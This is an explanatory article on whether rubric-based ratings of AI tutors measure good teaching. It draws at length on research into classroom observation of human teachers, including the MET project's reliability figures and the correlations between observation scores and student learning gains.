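# Can good tutoring by language models be measured validly?

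## What it means to measure good tutoring

An AI tutor is a language model set up to teach a student through dialogue or feedback. One such tutor, Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, already reaches millions of students. To judge how well an AI tutor teaches, researchers usually use a rubric, a written list of criteria with score levels. A rater, who may be a person or another language model, reads the tutor's replies and scores them against the rubric. American school systems have scored human teachers in much the same way since about 2009, and the research on those scores is older and larger than the research on AI tutors.

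### One mistake, two replies

Suppose a ten-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 and writes 2/5, having added the tops and the bottoms separately. One tutor explains that the pieces must be the same size, rewrites the sum as 3/6 + 2/6, gives the answer 5/6 and praises the effort. Another tutor asks only whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. (It is less, so adding a third to a half has apparently made the half shrink.)

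A rater using a typical rubric would probably score the question higher than the demonstration. In their survey of the field, *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) list the usual criteria: whether the tutor identifies the mistake, locates it, guides the student and gives feedback that the student can act on. They add that a good tutor often withholds the answer. A strict rater could still mark the question down because it doesn't tell the pupil where the error is.

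The pupil may well prefer the demonstration because it is quick and kind and finishes the homework, but either reply could lead to a better score on a test a week later. If the pupil already understands equivalent fractions, the question may help them work out the error and remember it. A pupil who has never seen a common denominator learns from the question only that something is wrong, and might get more from seeing the sum done once. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial in UK classrooms, describes this as a "constant judgment call" between the long-term benefits of struggle and the risk that a frustrated student gives up.

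These measures have also given different results in real studies. Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system, Ruffle&Riley, that raised students' engagement but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage over reading. They also cite delayed tests in which immediate success and durable learning diverged.

### Reliability, validity and learning

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between the tutors or teachers scored, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest is noise from, among other things, the choice of rater and the choice of lesson. Take made-up numbers: lasting differences between tutors contribute 0.4 to the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean), and noise contributes 0.6. The reliability of a single score is then

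0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.40.

Averaging four scores with independent noise cuts the noise variance to 0.15 and raises the reliability to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 0.73. But high reliability is easy to achieve with a score that doesn't measure good tutoring. For example, raters would agree perfectly on the number of words in a reply, but word count is a poor measure of teaching.

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American professional bodies for educational research, psychology and educational measurement (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. The education researcher Shepard (2016) explains that this definition deliberately makes interpretation and use a single idea. So nobody can certify a tutoring rubric as valid once and for all. The same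 scores might work well for screening out tutors that give away answers, but badly for deciding which tutor a school should buy.

Learning has to be measured separately, most simply by the learning gain, which is the improvement from a test before teaching to an unaided test after it. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE graduate admissions test, measures this gain in percentage points, so a student who goes from 40% correct to 55% has gained 15. A gain alone does not show that the tutor caused it, because students also improve through practice or from taking the first test. The study therefore included a group without tutoring. It also withheld the second test from the AI tutors so that they could not coach students on its questions.

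Researchers can rarely compare a classroom teacher's students with a group that gets no teaching, and some teachers regularly get stronger students than others. Researchers therefore estimate a teacher's value-added. They predict each student's score from earlier scores and background, then average the differences between the students' actual and predicted scores. Factors missing from the prediction can distort this estimate. For example, if one teacher's students get more help at home and no variable records that help, the teacher gets credit for its effect.

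Tests use different scales, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.25 SD moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

### Three claims behind one score

Researchers can use a good rubric score to support claims that vary widely in strength. The most modest is that the tutor asked guiding questions and withheld the answer in the replies the rater read. To defend this claim about behavior, a researcher needs clear criteria and raters who apply them accurately.

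A claim about a tutor's disposition goes further than a claim about one reply. It is true only if the tutor tends to act the same way with other students, on other topics, and late in a conversation as well as early. A tutor that asks a good question about fractions may still give the answer as soon as the student complains. Scoring the question more carefully cannot show whether it will. The researcher needs many conversations, drawn from the situations in which students will use the tutor.

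Most people care whether students learn more because of what the tutor does. Even a strong correlation between rubric scores and learning gains can mislead them about this. For example, tutors that ask good questions might also make fewer arithmetic errors, and their accuracy might explain all of the gains. In that case, a school could still use the rubric to choose between those tutors, but a developer who trained a weak tutor to ask more questions would raise its score without helping students learn more.

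Researchers on classroom observation have worked out this kind of argument in detail. *Handout for Courtney Bell's Keynote* (Bell, 2012) lists eighteen assumptions that link an observer's score to better student learning, each with analyses that could test it. One assumption is that observers apply the scoring rule accurately and consistently, which researchers can check by comparing their scores with those of master observers. Another is that the sampled lessons represent all the relevant ones. The last is that changes in student learning are due to changes in teaching. A companion article, *An Argument Approach to Observation Protocol Validity* (Bell, Gitomer and colleagues, 2012), illustrates the approach for one observation instrument with data from 82 algebra classrooms.

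A list like this shows where evidence is missing, but even evidence for each step may not support the whole argument. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that, in AI evaluation generally, support for each of two inferences does not by itself support the two combined. The conclusion of one study has to match the starting point of the other in system, population, conditions and outcome. Suppose one study shows that a model scores well on a tutoring rubric, and a separate trial shows that students learned from a product built on that model. Both studies may be sound, and the trial supports the product. But the trial does not validate the rubric score, because the product has its own instructions and students, and the trial would have had the same result if the rubric had never been written.

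### How American schools came to score teachers

Before 2009, most American school systems evaluated teachers rarely and only as a formality. That year TNTP's *The Widget Effect*, a report on 12 districts in four states, found that less than 1 percent of teachers were rated unsatisfactory and almost three in four got no specific feedback on how to improve. The Obama administration then pushed states to reform teacher evaluation. It offered $4.35 billion in competitive grants through Race to the Top, and it asked for reforms in exchange for waivers from the No Child Left Behind law, under which every student was supposed to reach proficiency by 2014. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 states and Washington, DC adopted major reforms between 2009 and 2017. Typically, administrators scored every teacher annually with an observation rubric,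 and most of the new systems also included a measure of student growth. Bleiberg and colleagues estimate the cost to public schools at roughly $2 billion a year.

The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project aimed to find out which measures such systems could rely on. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded it, and Thomas Kane, a Harvard economist who also held a post at the foundation, led it. The news outlet CommonWealth Beacon puts its cost at $45 million over three years. The *Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) Longitudinal Database Guide*, from ICPSR, the archive that holds the data, reports that 2,741 teachers in 317 schools took part in 2009–10 and 2,086 teachers the following year. They taught grades 4 to 9 in six large districts, including New York City, Dallas and Denver, though the project's own final list adds Pittsburgh. All the teachers were volunteers, so the sample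 does not represent American teachers as a whole.

For each teacher, the MET project gathered videos of lessons, student surveys, a test of the teacher's knowledge of how to teach the subject, and students' results on state tests and on harder supplementary ones. In the second year, researchers randomly assigned class lists to teachers within schools to check whether teachers who had looked effective really produced more learning. The project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reports these results in student-level standard deviations (SD) and equates 0.25 SD with roughly a year of schooling, which helps in interpreting the much smaller numbers common in this literature.

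The MET project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (January 2012) is the main observation study. About 900 trained raters used five instruments to score 7,491 videos of 1,333 teachers in grades 4 to 8.

| Instrument | Emphasis | Parts scored in MET | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Teaching (FFT) | Intellectual engagement, any subject | 8 components | 4 points |
| Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) | Interactions between teacher and students, any subject | 11 dimensions, plus student engagement | 7 points |
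| Protocol for Language Arts Teaching Observations (PLATO Prime) | Modeling, explicit strategies and guided practice in English | 6 elements | 4 points |
| Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI Lite) | Accuracy and meaning in mathematics | 6 elements | 3 points |
| UTeach Teacher Observation Protocol (UTOP) | Mathematics and science, from inquiry to direct instruction | 22 subsections | 5 points |

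The instruments also differ in what they count as good teaching. On questioning, an FFT rater gives the lowest level to a teacher who points at a slide and asks what it says, and the highest only when students start raising higher-order questions themselves. PLATO gives weight to modeling a strategy and teaching it explicitly. The two tutors in the fractions example could easily rank in the opposite order under rubrics that differ this much. FFT also lost two components when it was scored from video. One was flexibility and responsiveness, which was dropped because raters could not judge it without asking the teacher how the lesson was planned. Raters who see only a transcript of an AI tutor face a similar difficulty, because whether a reply suits the pupil depends on things about the pupil that the transcript may not contain.

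The project's research partners included the developers of all five instruments. Its 2012 brief defines "validity" more narrowly than the testing standards do, as the extent to which observation results are related to student outcomes. All five instruments met this definition because higher scores went with larger achievement gains, though the same teacher often received different scores from different observers or on different lessons.

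### Where research on AI tutors stands

No project like MET has yet compared the main rubrics for AI tutors with each other and with student learning on a similar scale. Adak and colleagues have, however, audited the kinds of evidence that researchers have gathered. They searched for work on conversational tutors published from 2022 to the end of August 2026, coded 88 studies, and placed each on a five-level ladder according to the strongest claim about learners that it directly supports. The table adds what each level might look like for the pupil in the fractions example.

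| Level | Evidence | With the fractions pupil | Studies that stop here | Studies here or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | A component or response works | The software detects the error | 12 | 88 (100%) |
| E2 | Pedagogical quality | A rater judges the reply to be good teaching | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
| E3 | Later task or interaction behavior | The pupil corrects the sum during the session | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
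| E4 | Learning gain in real students | The pupil does better on an unaided test | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
| E5 | Transfer or delayed retention | The pupil still can a month later, or on a new kind of problem | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

Of the 88 studies, 49 went no further than judging teaching quality. Ten measured human learning directly, and only one met the audit's strict criterion for transfer or delayed retention.

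Adak and colleagues warn that these shares are not failure rates, because many of the papers never set out to show that anyone learned. Some build a better model of what the learner knows, and others build a simulated student (a language model playing the learner) or an automatic rater. The ladder also does not rank the quality of the work, so a careful study at E2 may be better research than a sloppy one at E4. A fairer denominator is the 62 studies whose tutor follows an explicit teaching strategy, of which 10, or 16.1%, measured human learning. Among the 34 that report any later outcome for the learner or the task, the share is 29.4%. Leaving out papers with other aims therefore narrows the gap but does not close it. Several controlled trials found that AI tutors improved learning, under conditions that varied a good deal from trial to trial.

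Adak and colleagues coded ambiguous cases as absent, which if anything lowers the counts, and the literature leans heavily toward mathematics and programming, where right answers are easy to check. The ladder also has no rung for disposition, meaning how a tutor generally behaves. A study that scored one reply in each of a few dialogues and a study that followed a tutor through hundreds of long conversations can both sit at E2, although only the second gives much evidence of disposition. Evidence that scores carry over to new settings seems even scarcer. *Beyond Agreement* (2025), a critique of how researchers label educational data, reports finding no examples of it in educational AI.

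## How consistently trained observers score teachers

Researchers often check a rubric by having two observers score the same lessons and counting how often their scores match. In *Exploring Differences in Measurement and Reporting of Classroom Observation Inter-Rater Reliability*, Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones (2018) reviewed 17 studies from two leading journals in mathematics and reading education. The studies tended to report agreement above 80 percent, with little attention to how far apart the scores were when observers disagreed. Wilhelm, Rouse and Jones also asked methodologists and searched textbooks for the origin of the customary cutoff of .7 or .8, but didn't find it. They suspect the field mistakenly borrowed it from rules for test questions.

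### Why percent agreement misleads

Raters will often agree by chance about whether something rare happened. Suppose teachers do something in one lesson out of ten, and two raters who aren't watching each mark it as present in a random 10 percent of lessons. They will agree on 82 percent of lessons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so it would be zero here.

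Scores that crowd into one level cause the same trouble. When MET project raters used the Framework for Teaching (FFT), they gave 5,235 of 7,446 lessons a 3 out of 4 for managing student behavior. Two people who handed out scores at random in those proportions would match exactly about 55 percent of the time. To pass certification on FFT, a rater had to match the experts' scores exactly only 50 percent of the time. (Random scoring might still have failed, because the certification videos may have covered a wider range of teaching.)

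Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, found that agreement between raters can be badly misleading. Nine raters used the Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) to score three lessons by each of eight middle school teachers. For each item, Hill and her coauthors compared the raters' agreement with the share of score variation that came from lasting differences between teachers.

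| MQI item | Rater agreement | Variation due to teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Major mathematical errors | 85% | 13% |
| Developing generalizations | 83% | 0% |
| Representations | 69% | 1% |
| Mathematical language | 55% | 42% |

Mathematical language had the worst agreement of the four items but was by far the best at telling teachers apart. On the two items with the highest agreement, raters were probably agreeing most of the time that nothing had happened. A developer who kept only items with agreement above 80 percent would have dropped mathematical language and kept an item that couldn't distinguish these teachers at all.

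A single agreement figure can also average over very different cases. Zepeda and Jimenez had 42 principals and assistant principals score four videos that spanned the range of teaching quality, and consistency between raters varied across the levels. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their scores never match, but they rank every lesson identically. This disagreement is harmless if both raters score every teacher, but unfair if each teacher gets only one of them.

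### Dividing up the variation

Even perfect agreement about Tuesday's lesson says nothing about Thursday's. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, handles lessons and raters in one calculation. It treats each score as an overall average plus several separate contributions:

- the teacher, meaning whatever is stable about this person's teaching
- the lesson, because teachers have off days and some topics suit a rubric better than others
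- the rater, because some people are harsher than others with everyone
- the teacher-by-rater interaction, as when one rater likes a particular teacher's style in every lesson and another never does
- a residual, which includes disagreements about particular lessons and plain chance

In a generalizability study, several raters score several lessons by each teacher. The researchers then estimate how much each contribution varies, which gives its variance component. Only the teacher component is what a school wants to know. The rest is error, and averaging over more scores reduces it, but each component shrinks only with the thing that causes it. More lessons from the same rater will not dilute that rater's harshness. Reliability is therefore

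T / (T + L/n<sub>l</sub> + R/n<sub>r</sub> + TR/n<sub>r</sub> + E/n<sub>s</sub>),

where T, L, R, TR and E are the components in the order of the list, n<sub>l</sub> is the number of lessons, n<sub>r</sub> the number of raters and n<sub>s</sub> the total number of scores.

In the MET project's 2012 observation study, the teacher accounted for 37 percent of the variance in overall FFT scores, the lesson for 10 percent, the rater for 6 percent and the particular class of students for 4 percent. The remaining 43 percent was residual. The class component doesn't shrink in the calculations below because they assume that all the lessons come from one class. The project did not estimate a separate teacher-by-rater component, so any such variation is included in the residual.

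| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one lesson | 37 / (37 + 4 + 10 + 6 + 43) | 0.37 |
| One rater, four lessons | 37 / (37 + 4 + 2.5 + 6 + 10.75) | 0.61 at most |
| Four raters, all on the same lesson | 37 / (37 + 4 + 10 + 1.5 + 10.75) | 0.58 |
| Four raters, each on a different lesson | 37 / (37 + 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 10.75) | 0.66 |

The MET project published the first and last of these results (giving the last as 0.67, presumably because it used unrounded components). The middle two follow from the same formula. The figure for one rater on four lessons is an upper limit, reached only if the whole residual averages out across lessons. If half of the residual came from raters' lasting opinions of particular teachers, the figure would be 0.48.

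Adding more raters to one lesson soon stops helping. Unlimited raters would eliminate the rater and residual terms, but reliability would still reach only 37 / (37 + 4 + 10), or about 0.73. For the Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS), on which scores varied more from lesson to lesson, the ceiling is 0.53.

If true quality and errors both follow bell curves, a reliability of 0.66 means that a teacher who scores at the average has a 95 percent chance of truly being between about the 13th and 87th percentiles. With a single observation, which has a reliability of 0.37, the range is about the 6th to the 94th. Scores like these can separate groups of teachers, but they are a weak basis for a decision about one teacher near the average.

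With four lessons and four raters, the reliability of the overall score was between 0.63 and 0.67 on every MET instrument except MQI, where it was 0.39. *Classroom assignments as measures of teaching quality* reports a reliability of about 0.65 for four observations per teacher.

Scores on single criteria were much less reliable than totals. For FFT's component on questioning and discussion, which is close to what people want to know about a tutor, reliability was 0.15 with one observation and 0.38 with four. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* reports the same pattern for trainee teachers, with 0.91 for the full observation protocol but only 0.51 for its weakest dimension, professional commitment. A reliable total therefore does not justify detailed feedback on each criterion.

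In the MET data, one general factor accounted for 91 percent of the differences between teachers across the eight FFT components. Teachers who manage behavior well may also ask good questions, but the project's researchers also raised the possibility that raters who are tracking many things at once form one impression and let it influence their other scores. If most raters shared that impression, totals could look dependable even if the component scores were distorted. Generalizability theory cannot distinguish these explanations, because it would count the shared impression as a property of the teacher.

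### Principals and peers in Hillsborough County

The raters in that study were strangers to the teachers. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* (Ho and Kane, 2013) tested the kind of people who normally observe teachers. Its 129 observers, recruited in Hillsborough County, Florida, were 53 principals and assistant principals and 76 peer observers, who are teachers on leave from the classroom to observe others. Each observer gave 24 scores to videos of lessons by 67 volunteer teachers, for more than 3,000 scores on the district's version of FFT. The MET project's final brief gives the reliability of several ways to use observers' time.

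| Who observes each teacher | Viewing time | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Own administrator, one lesson | 45 minutes | 0.51 |
| Own administrator, two lessons | 90 minutes | 0.58 |
| Two administrators from the school, one lesson each | 90 minutes | 0.67 |
| Own administrator for one lesson, plus three peers for 15 minutes each | 90 minutes | 0.67 |

Several other combinations also passed 0.65, and the best of those in the brief reached 0.72. For the same 90 minutes of observation, adding a second observer raised reliability more than twice as much as a second visit from the first observer.

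These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the error comes from the observer. If the variance of a single score is 1, then 0.51 reflects the teacher and 0.49 is error. A second lesson with a new observer should halve all of the error and give a reliability of 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.245), or 0.68, which is about what Ho and Kane found. When the same observer scored the second lesson, the reliability was only 0.58, which implies that the error fell only to about 0.37. Roughly half of the original error must therefore come from the observer. If so, a principal who watched a teacher every day of the year would reach a reliability of only about 0.67, no better than two principals who each watched one lesson.

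Part of the reason may be that first impressions persist. When observers formed a good or bad opinion of a teacher in the first several videos, it tended to affect their later scores, so four scores from one observer partly repeat the same judgment.

Ho and Kane also found that observers rarely used the top or bottom of the four-point scale, so scores differed mainly in whether they were a 2 or a 3. This makes it harder to identify the very best and worst teachers, and makes small differences in leniency matter more. Administrators scored their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than peers did. Yet they ranked those teachers in much the same order as outsiders did, which suggests that they weren't simply rewarding favorites. Administrators also spread their scores more widely than peers did, which increased reliability.

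Some teachers might object that an observer could arrive on a bad day. A district could instead let teachers choose which lessons to submit. In Hillsborough, this raised the average score but preserved the teachers' ranking, so a district could use chosen lessons to decide who needs help first. It couldn't use them to learn what ordinary teaching looks like. Nor could it use them to judge whether a teacher meets a fixed standard, unless the standard accounted for teachers choosing their own lessons.

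### The same rubric with other raters and teachers

Hill and her coauthors argue that talking about an instrument's reliability is misleading, because reliability also depends on the raters, their training and the scoring design. For example, lasting differences between teachers accounted for 43 percent of the variation in MQI scores for mathematical richness in their study, but 8 percent in the MET project's data.

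Several things could explain the gap. Hill and her coauthors deliberately picked eight teachers with different levels of mathematical knowledge, so the teachers probably varied more than usual, and reliability is higher when the people scored differ more. MET used a shortened version of MQI and a large pool of raters trained online, who reported trouble reading the whiteboard in about 20 percent of videos. A district that chose MQI because of the smaller study could have ended up with much less reliable scores than it expected.

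Hill and her coauthors also calculated how reliable scores would be under different designs. With one rater and four lessons, reliability would be 0.69 for richness, 0.63 for errors and 0.77 for student participation in reasoning. With two raters on each of three lessons, it would be 0.77, 0.71 and 0.81. They considered this second design the best value for research.

These figures apply to ranking teachers whom the same raters have scored. A harsh rater lowers every teacher's score equally, so the ranking stays the same. If a school instead compares each teacher with a fixed standard, for example to grant tenure, the rater's harshness adds error to the scores. For this use, with two raters and three lessons, reliability for student participation fell from 0.81 to 0.60, because raters differed widely in how generously they scored it. Hill and her coauthors estimate that getting back to 0.81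 would take at least three more raters per lesson and three more lessons per teacher.

Reliability varies more outside research projects. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings* (Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero, 2026) studied 100 teachers at Enseñá por Argentina, a nonprofit that places college graduates in schools that struggle to hire. Its staff had combined parts of several American rubrics into their own. Raters and teachers got one hour of training, and the organization used the scores to decide who needed support. The reliability of teachers' average scores ranged from 0 to 0.75, averaging 0.48 during two weeks of practice teaching and 0.64 during the school year.

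One of their results seems to contradict Hillsborough. During practice teaching, reliability was highest when the same peer scored both of a teacher's lessons and lowest when a different peer scored each. But only one person scored each lesson, and the peers, unlike the coaches, did not each observe several teachers, so high scores from a generous peer look the same as high scores for a good teacher. The higher reliability with a single peer probably partly reflects that peer's leniency, which would disappear if someone else scored the lessons. The lower reliability with different peers is probably closer to what a school needs to know.

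Ganimian and his coauthors also collected 45 estimates for a single observation from 15 earlier studies, nearly all of them American. The median was 0.38, and only three estimates reached 0.70. Their own single-observation results from Argentina averaged 0.39, close to that median. But the estimates vary so widely that an organization can't safely assume its own result is typical.

*Identifying Effective Teachers* (Filmer, Molina and Wane, 2020) used four instruments to score teachers in about 100 schools in Tanzania. Observers in the classroom used two of them, which were mostly checklists of what the teacher was doing. Raters used the other two, CLASS and the newer Teach, to judge quality from video. All four had problems with consistency between raters. Raters were most consistent on the share of time spent teaching, which takes little judgment to score, and less consistent on some of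 the subjective ratings.

Filmer and his coauthors add that the raters' scores correlated weakly but were seldom far apart. This can happen when most lessons get similar scores. If almost every lesson gets a 3 or a 4 on a seven-point scale, two raters will nearly always be within a point of each other, even if they disagree about which lessons are better.

### What training and recalibration repaired

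MET raters trained for 17 to 25 hours, depending on the instrument. For every instrument except the UTeach protocol (UTOP), they then had to pass a test in which they scored videos that experts had already scored. Within two attempts, 77 percent passed, ranging from 83 percent on FFT to 56 percent on MQI, and the rest were not allowed to score. The MET project also mixed expert-scored videos into the raters' normal work without telling them which ones, and supervisors worked with raters whose scores were often far off. Joe, Tocci and colleagues (2013) draw on their experience of building this system to advise school districts in *Foundations of Observation*.

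The main success was probably over harshness. On most of the MET instruments, consistent differences in severity between raters made up 10 percent or less of the variation in scores. But the same study offers no comparison with untrained raters, so it can't show how large these differences would otherwise have been. UTOP, whose raters trained partly in person but took no certification test, had the smallest rater component of all, at 3 percent. (Its developers also recruited their own raters and had them watch whole lessons, which may have helped.)

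Training didn't always make raters equally strict. Hill and her coauthors trained their raters for two days and excluded one of ten after a test. Differences in strictness still accounted for 29 percent of the variation in scores for student participation.

Raters disagreed more about particular lessons. Rater A would score one lesson higher than rater B, and then B would score the next one higher. This kind of disagreement goes into the residual, which was the largest component of variance for every overall MET score, at 34 to 53 percent. More practice with the scale may not fix this, since two well-trained raters can reasonably weigh the same half hour differently. Training raters also can't remove the variation in how a teacher teaches from one lesson to the next.

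A rater who passes a test may score differently months later, which researchers call rater drift. Wilhelm and her coauthors advise checking for it in any scoring that extends over time. Even after certification, MET raters on the four certified instruments had to pass a short calibration exercise at the start of every shift. About 9 percent of the time, they failed twice and could not score that day. The figure was 17 percent for the secondary school version of CLASS. Some of these raters had presumably drifted, though a short exercise is a noisy measure and will sometimes fail a good rater.

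In Tanzania, CLASS raters had to requalify every two weeks or every 20 video segments, whichever came first, but their scores were still less consistent than those of the Teach raters, for whom Filmer and his coauthors describe no such requirement. The test may have been too easy, since raters only had to be within one point of the expert's score at least 80 percent of the time. If the expert scores on a test video all lay between 3 and 5, a rater could pass by giving a 4 to everything. Frequent calibration can catch raters whose scores drift far from the expert's, but with a tolerance this wide it does little to make raters rank lessons in the same order.

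### What a reliable score costs

The most reliable designs spread the lessons over several observers. In Hillsborough, 90 minutes of observation per teacher was enough for a reliability above 0.65 if at least two observers shared it. In a district with 1,000 teachers, that takes 1,500 hours, twice as long as having principals observe each teacher once, not counting training, travel or writing up. For most instruments in the MET study, raters watched the first 30 minutes of each lesson, so scoring four lessons, each with a different rater, took about two hours per teacher. For research, Hill and her coauthors preferred a design with six full-lesson scorings, which takes roughly five hours per teacher.

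Shorter visits can save some observation time. In Hillsborough, scores from the first 15 minutes of a lesson were about 60 percent as reliable as scores from a full lesson and took a third of the time. The loss of reliability depends on the criterion. Hill and her coauthors found that cutting lessons to 30 minutes barely changed the reliability of scores for richness and errors but lowered it for student participation, from 0.81 to 0.68 in their preferred design. Some of the teaching that FFT covers often did not appear in the first 15 minutes, so the MET project recommends at least one or two full-length observations.

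It also warns against treating any of these numbers as a prescription. Its 2012 study used certified raters who had no personal ties to the teachers, and nothing was at stake. Principals know more about their teachers, which might help, but they may hesitate to be critical when a job depends on the score. As a cheap safeguard, a district can have an impartial outsider observe a random sample of, say, 100 teachers one more time and compare the two sets of scores.

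Measuring whether a teacher has improved is harder still. The difference between two years' scores contains the errors of both years, while most of what is stable about the teacher cancels out. If the scores in each year have the same spread and the same reliability ρ, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the difference is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the two years' scores. Take four lessons with four raters in each year, so that ρ is 0.67, and suppose that teachers' true quality correlates at 0.8 from one year to the next. Error then reduces the observed correlation r to 0.67 × 0.8, or about 0.54, and the reliability of the change is only about 0.29. Eight observations by eight trained people would thus say less about a teacher's improvement than one observation says about the teacher's current level.

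## How closely observation scores follow student gains

To check whether observation scores reflect teaching that helps students learn, researchers correlate them with teachers' value-added, an estimate of how much more or less their students gained than similar students elsewhere. A correlation of 0 would mean that observation scores don't help predict gains, and 1 that they predict them perfectly. In older research, the correlations were usually positive but rarely strong. *Do the Numbers Add Up?* (Herlihy, 2014) reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.4 for studies that related particular classroom behaviors to student results, and 0.30 to 0.40 for rubrics that principals filled in.

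### The MET correlations

The MET project compared each teacher's observation scores from one class with student gains in a different class, which the teacher taught either that year or the year before. If both measures came from the same class, they could rise together even if the teacher caused neither increase. For example, an unusually attentive class will probably learn more than the value-added model predicts, because the model doesn't adjust for attentiveness, and raters who see the engaged class on video may credit the teacher. Using a different class avoids this problem unless the teacher gets attentive classes every year. Only the random assignment in the project's second year could rule that out.

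| Instrument and subject | Correlation with gains in another class | Correlation with gains in the previous year | Gap in another class's gains, top vs. bottom quarter of teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS, math | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.10 SD |
| FFT, math | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 SD |
| UTOP, math | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.07 SD |
| MQI, math | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 SD |
| CLASS, English | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 SD |
| FFT, English | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 SD |
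| PLATO, English | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.04 SD |

Every correlation is positive, but even at 0.18, observation scores account for only about 3 percent of the variation in the other class's gains. By the project's conversion, the FFT gap equals about two and a half months of schooling in math and less than one month in English.

These figures are a poor basis for choosing between instruments. In English, PLATO did best of the three when the comparison used student gains in another class and worst when it used gains from the previous year, and the project had no clear explanation. UTOP's results come from a subsample of only 250 teachers.

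Districts that used observations for real evaluations got similar results. *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (Whitehurst, Chingos and Lindquist, 2014) found a correlation of 0.20 between observation scores and the next year's value-added in four urban districts. The correlation between value-added and the next year's observation scores was higher, at 0.28, possibly because principals already knew the previous year's test results when they scored the lessons.

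### How noise shrinks a correlation

A weak correlation could mean that both measures are noisy, that the rubric misses some of what helps students learn, or that the test misses some of what the rubric rewards. Noise is the easiest of these to quantify. If two measures contain independent random errors, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

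This shrinkage is called attenuation. A correlation is how much two measures vary together, divided by how much each varies on its own. Independent errors make each measure vary more, which increases the denominator, but they don't change how much the measures vary together.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.35. Observation scores from four lessons and four raters have a reliability of about 0.65, and 0.50 is at the high end of what researchers usually report for value-added. The observed correlation would be

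0.35 × √(0.65 × 0.50) = 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20.

With the same reliabilities, even a rubric that captured everything teachers do to raise test scores would show a correlation of only 0.57.

Value-added is noisy because classes are small and many things affect test scores. A few students may be ill on the day of the test, or one disruptive student may hold back the rest. In the MET project, teachers' value-added in one year correlated with their value-added in the next at 0.48 in math and 0.20 in English. The project corrected its results for this noise in value-added, which raised the correlations between observation scores and another class's math gains to between 0.16 and 0.26.

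Its observation scores were noisy too. In these comparisons each score averaged just two lessons, with a reliability of 0.40 to 0.43 on three of the math instruments and 0.20 on MQI. Correcting for both kinds of noise with the formula gives correlations of about 0.37 for CLASS, 0.30 for FFT, 0.40 for UTOP and 0.36 for MQI. So MQI looked like the worst predictor mainly because raters scored it less reliably. In English the corrected correlations are 0.14 for CLASS, 0.18 for FFT and 0.40 for PLATO, but these deserve little weight because the correction more than triples some very small correlations.

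The true correlations may be a little higher. Gains varied less among the project's volunteers than among other teachers in the same districts, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. But noise clearly explains only part of why the correlations are weak. At a correlation of 0.40, perfectly measured observation scores would account for only 16 percent of the variance in perfectly measured gains.

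The corrected figures are useful for judging what a rubric measures, but a principal making a decision has only the noisy score. The MET project simulated scores that correlated at 0.3 with teachers' underlying value-added, slightly higher than the correlations for its math instruments when value-added came from another class. Of the teachers who scored in the bottom quarter, 38 percent also had underlying value-added in the bottom quarter, compared with 25 percent by chance, and 14 percent had underlying value-added in the top quarter.

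Combining measures helped, mostly because the combination included test gains. A student survey correlated at 0.37 with underlying value-added in math, a higher correlation than any observation instrument had. An equal mix of FFT scores, the survey and state test gains reached 0.59, but gains alone reached 0.69. The main advantage of the mix was its higher reliability, 0.64 compared with 0.48 for gains alone. When the project chose the weights that best predicted gains, with CLASS as the observation instrument, observations got 9 percent of the weight, the survey 18 percent and earlier gains 73 percent.

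### What the rubrics may leave out

A total score can hide which parts of teaching matter most for test scores. *The content, predictive power, and potential bias* (Gill, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) regrouped the items of the five MET instruments into common dimensions and correlated seven of those dimensions with value-added. The correlations were corrected for noise in value-added but not in the observation scores.

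| Dimension | Correlation with underlying value-added |
|---|---|
| Classroom management | 0.28 |
| Students' intellectual engagement | 0.22 |
| Feedback and assessment | 0.20 |
| Supportive environment | 0.18 |
| Lesson structure | 0.18 |
| Language and discourse | 0.14 |
| Content understanding | 0.13 |

FFT scores for managing behavior correlated with student gains at 0.28, twice the 0.14 for questioning and discussion. Part of the difference may be noise, because raters score behavior management more reliably. With four lessons, the reliability of the scores is 0.59 for managing behavior and 0.38 for questioning and discussion. By the attenuation formula, this difference in reliability would lower a correlation of 0.28 to about 0.22, still well above 0.14. Only two of FFT's eight components cover classroom management, so a plain average of all eight probably dilutes its best predictor.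 However, the MET project's own tests mostly could not show that one part of an instrument mattered more than another, and the project did not recommend dropping any.

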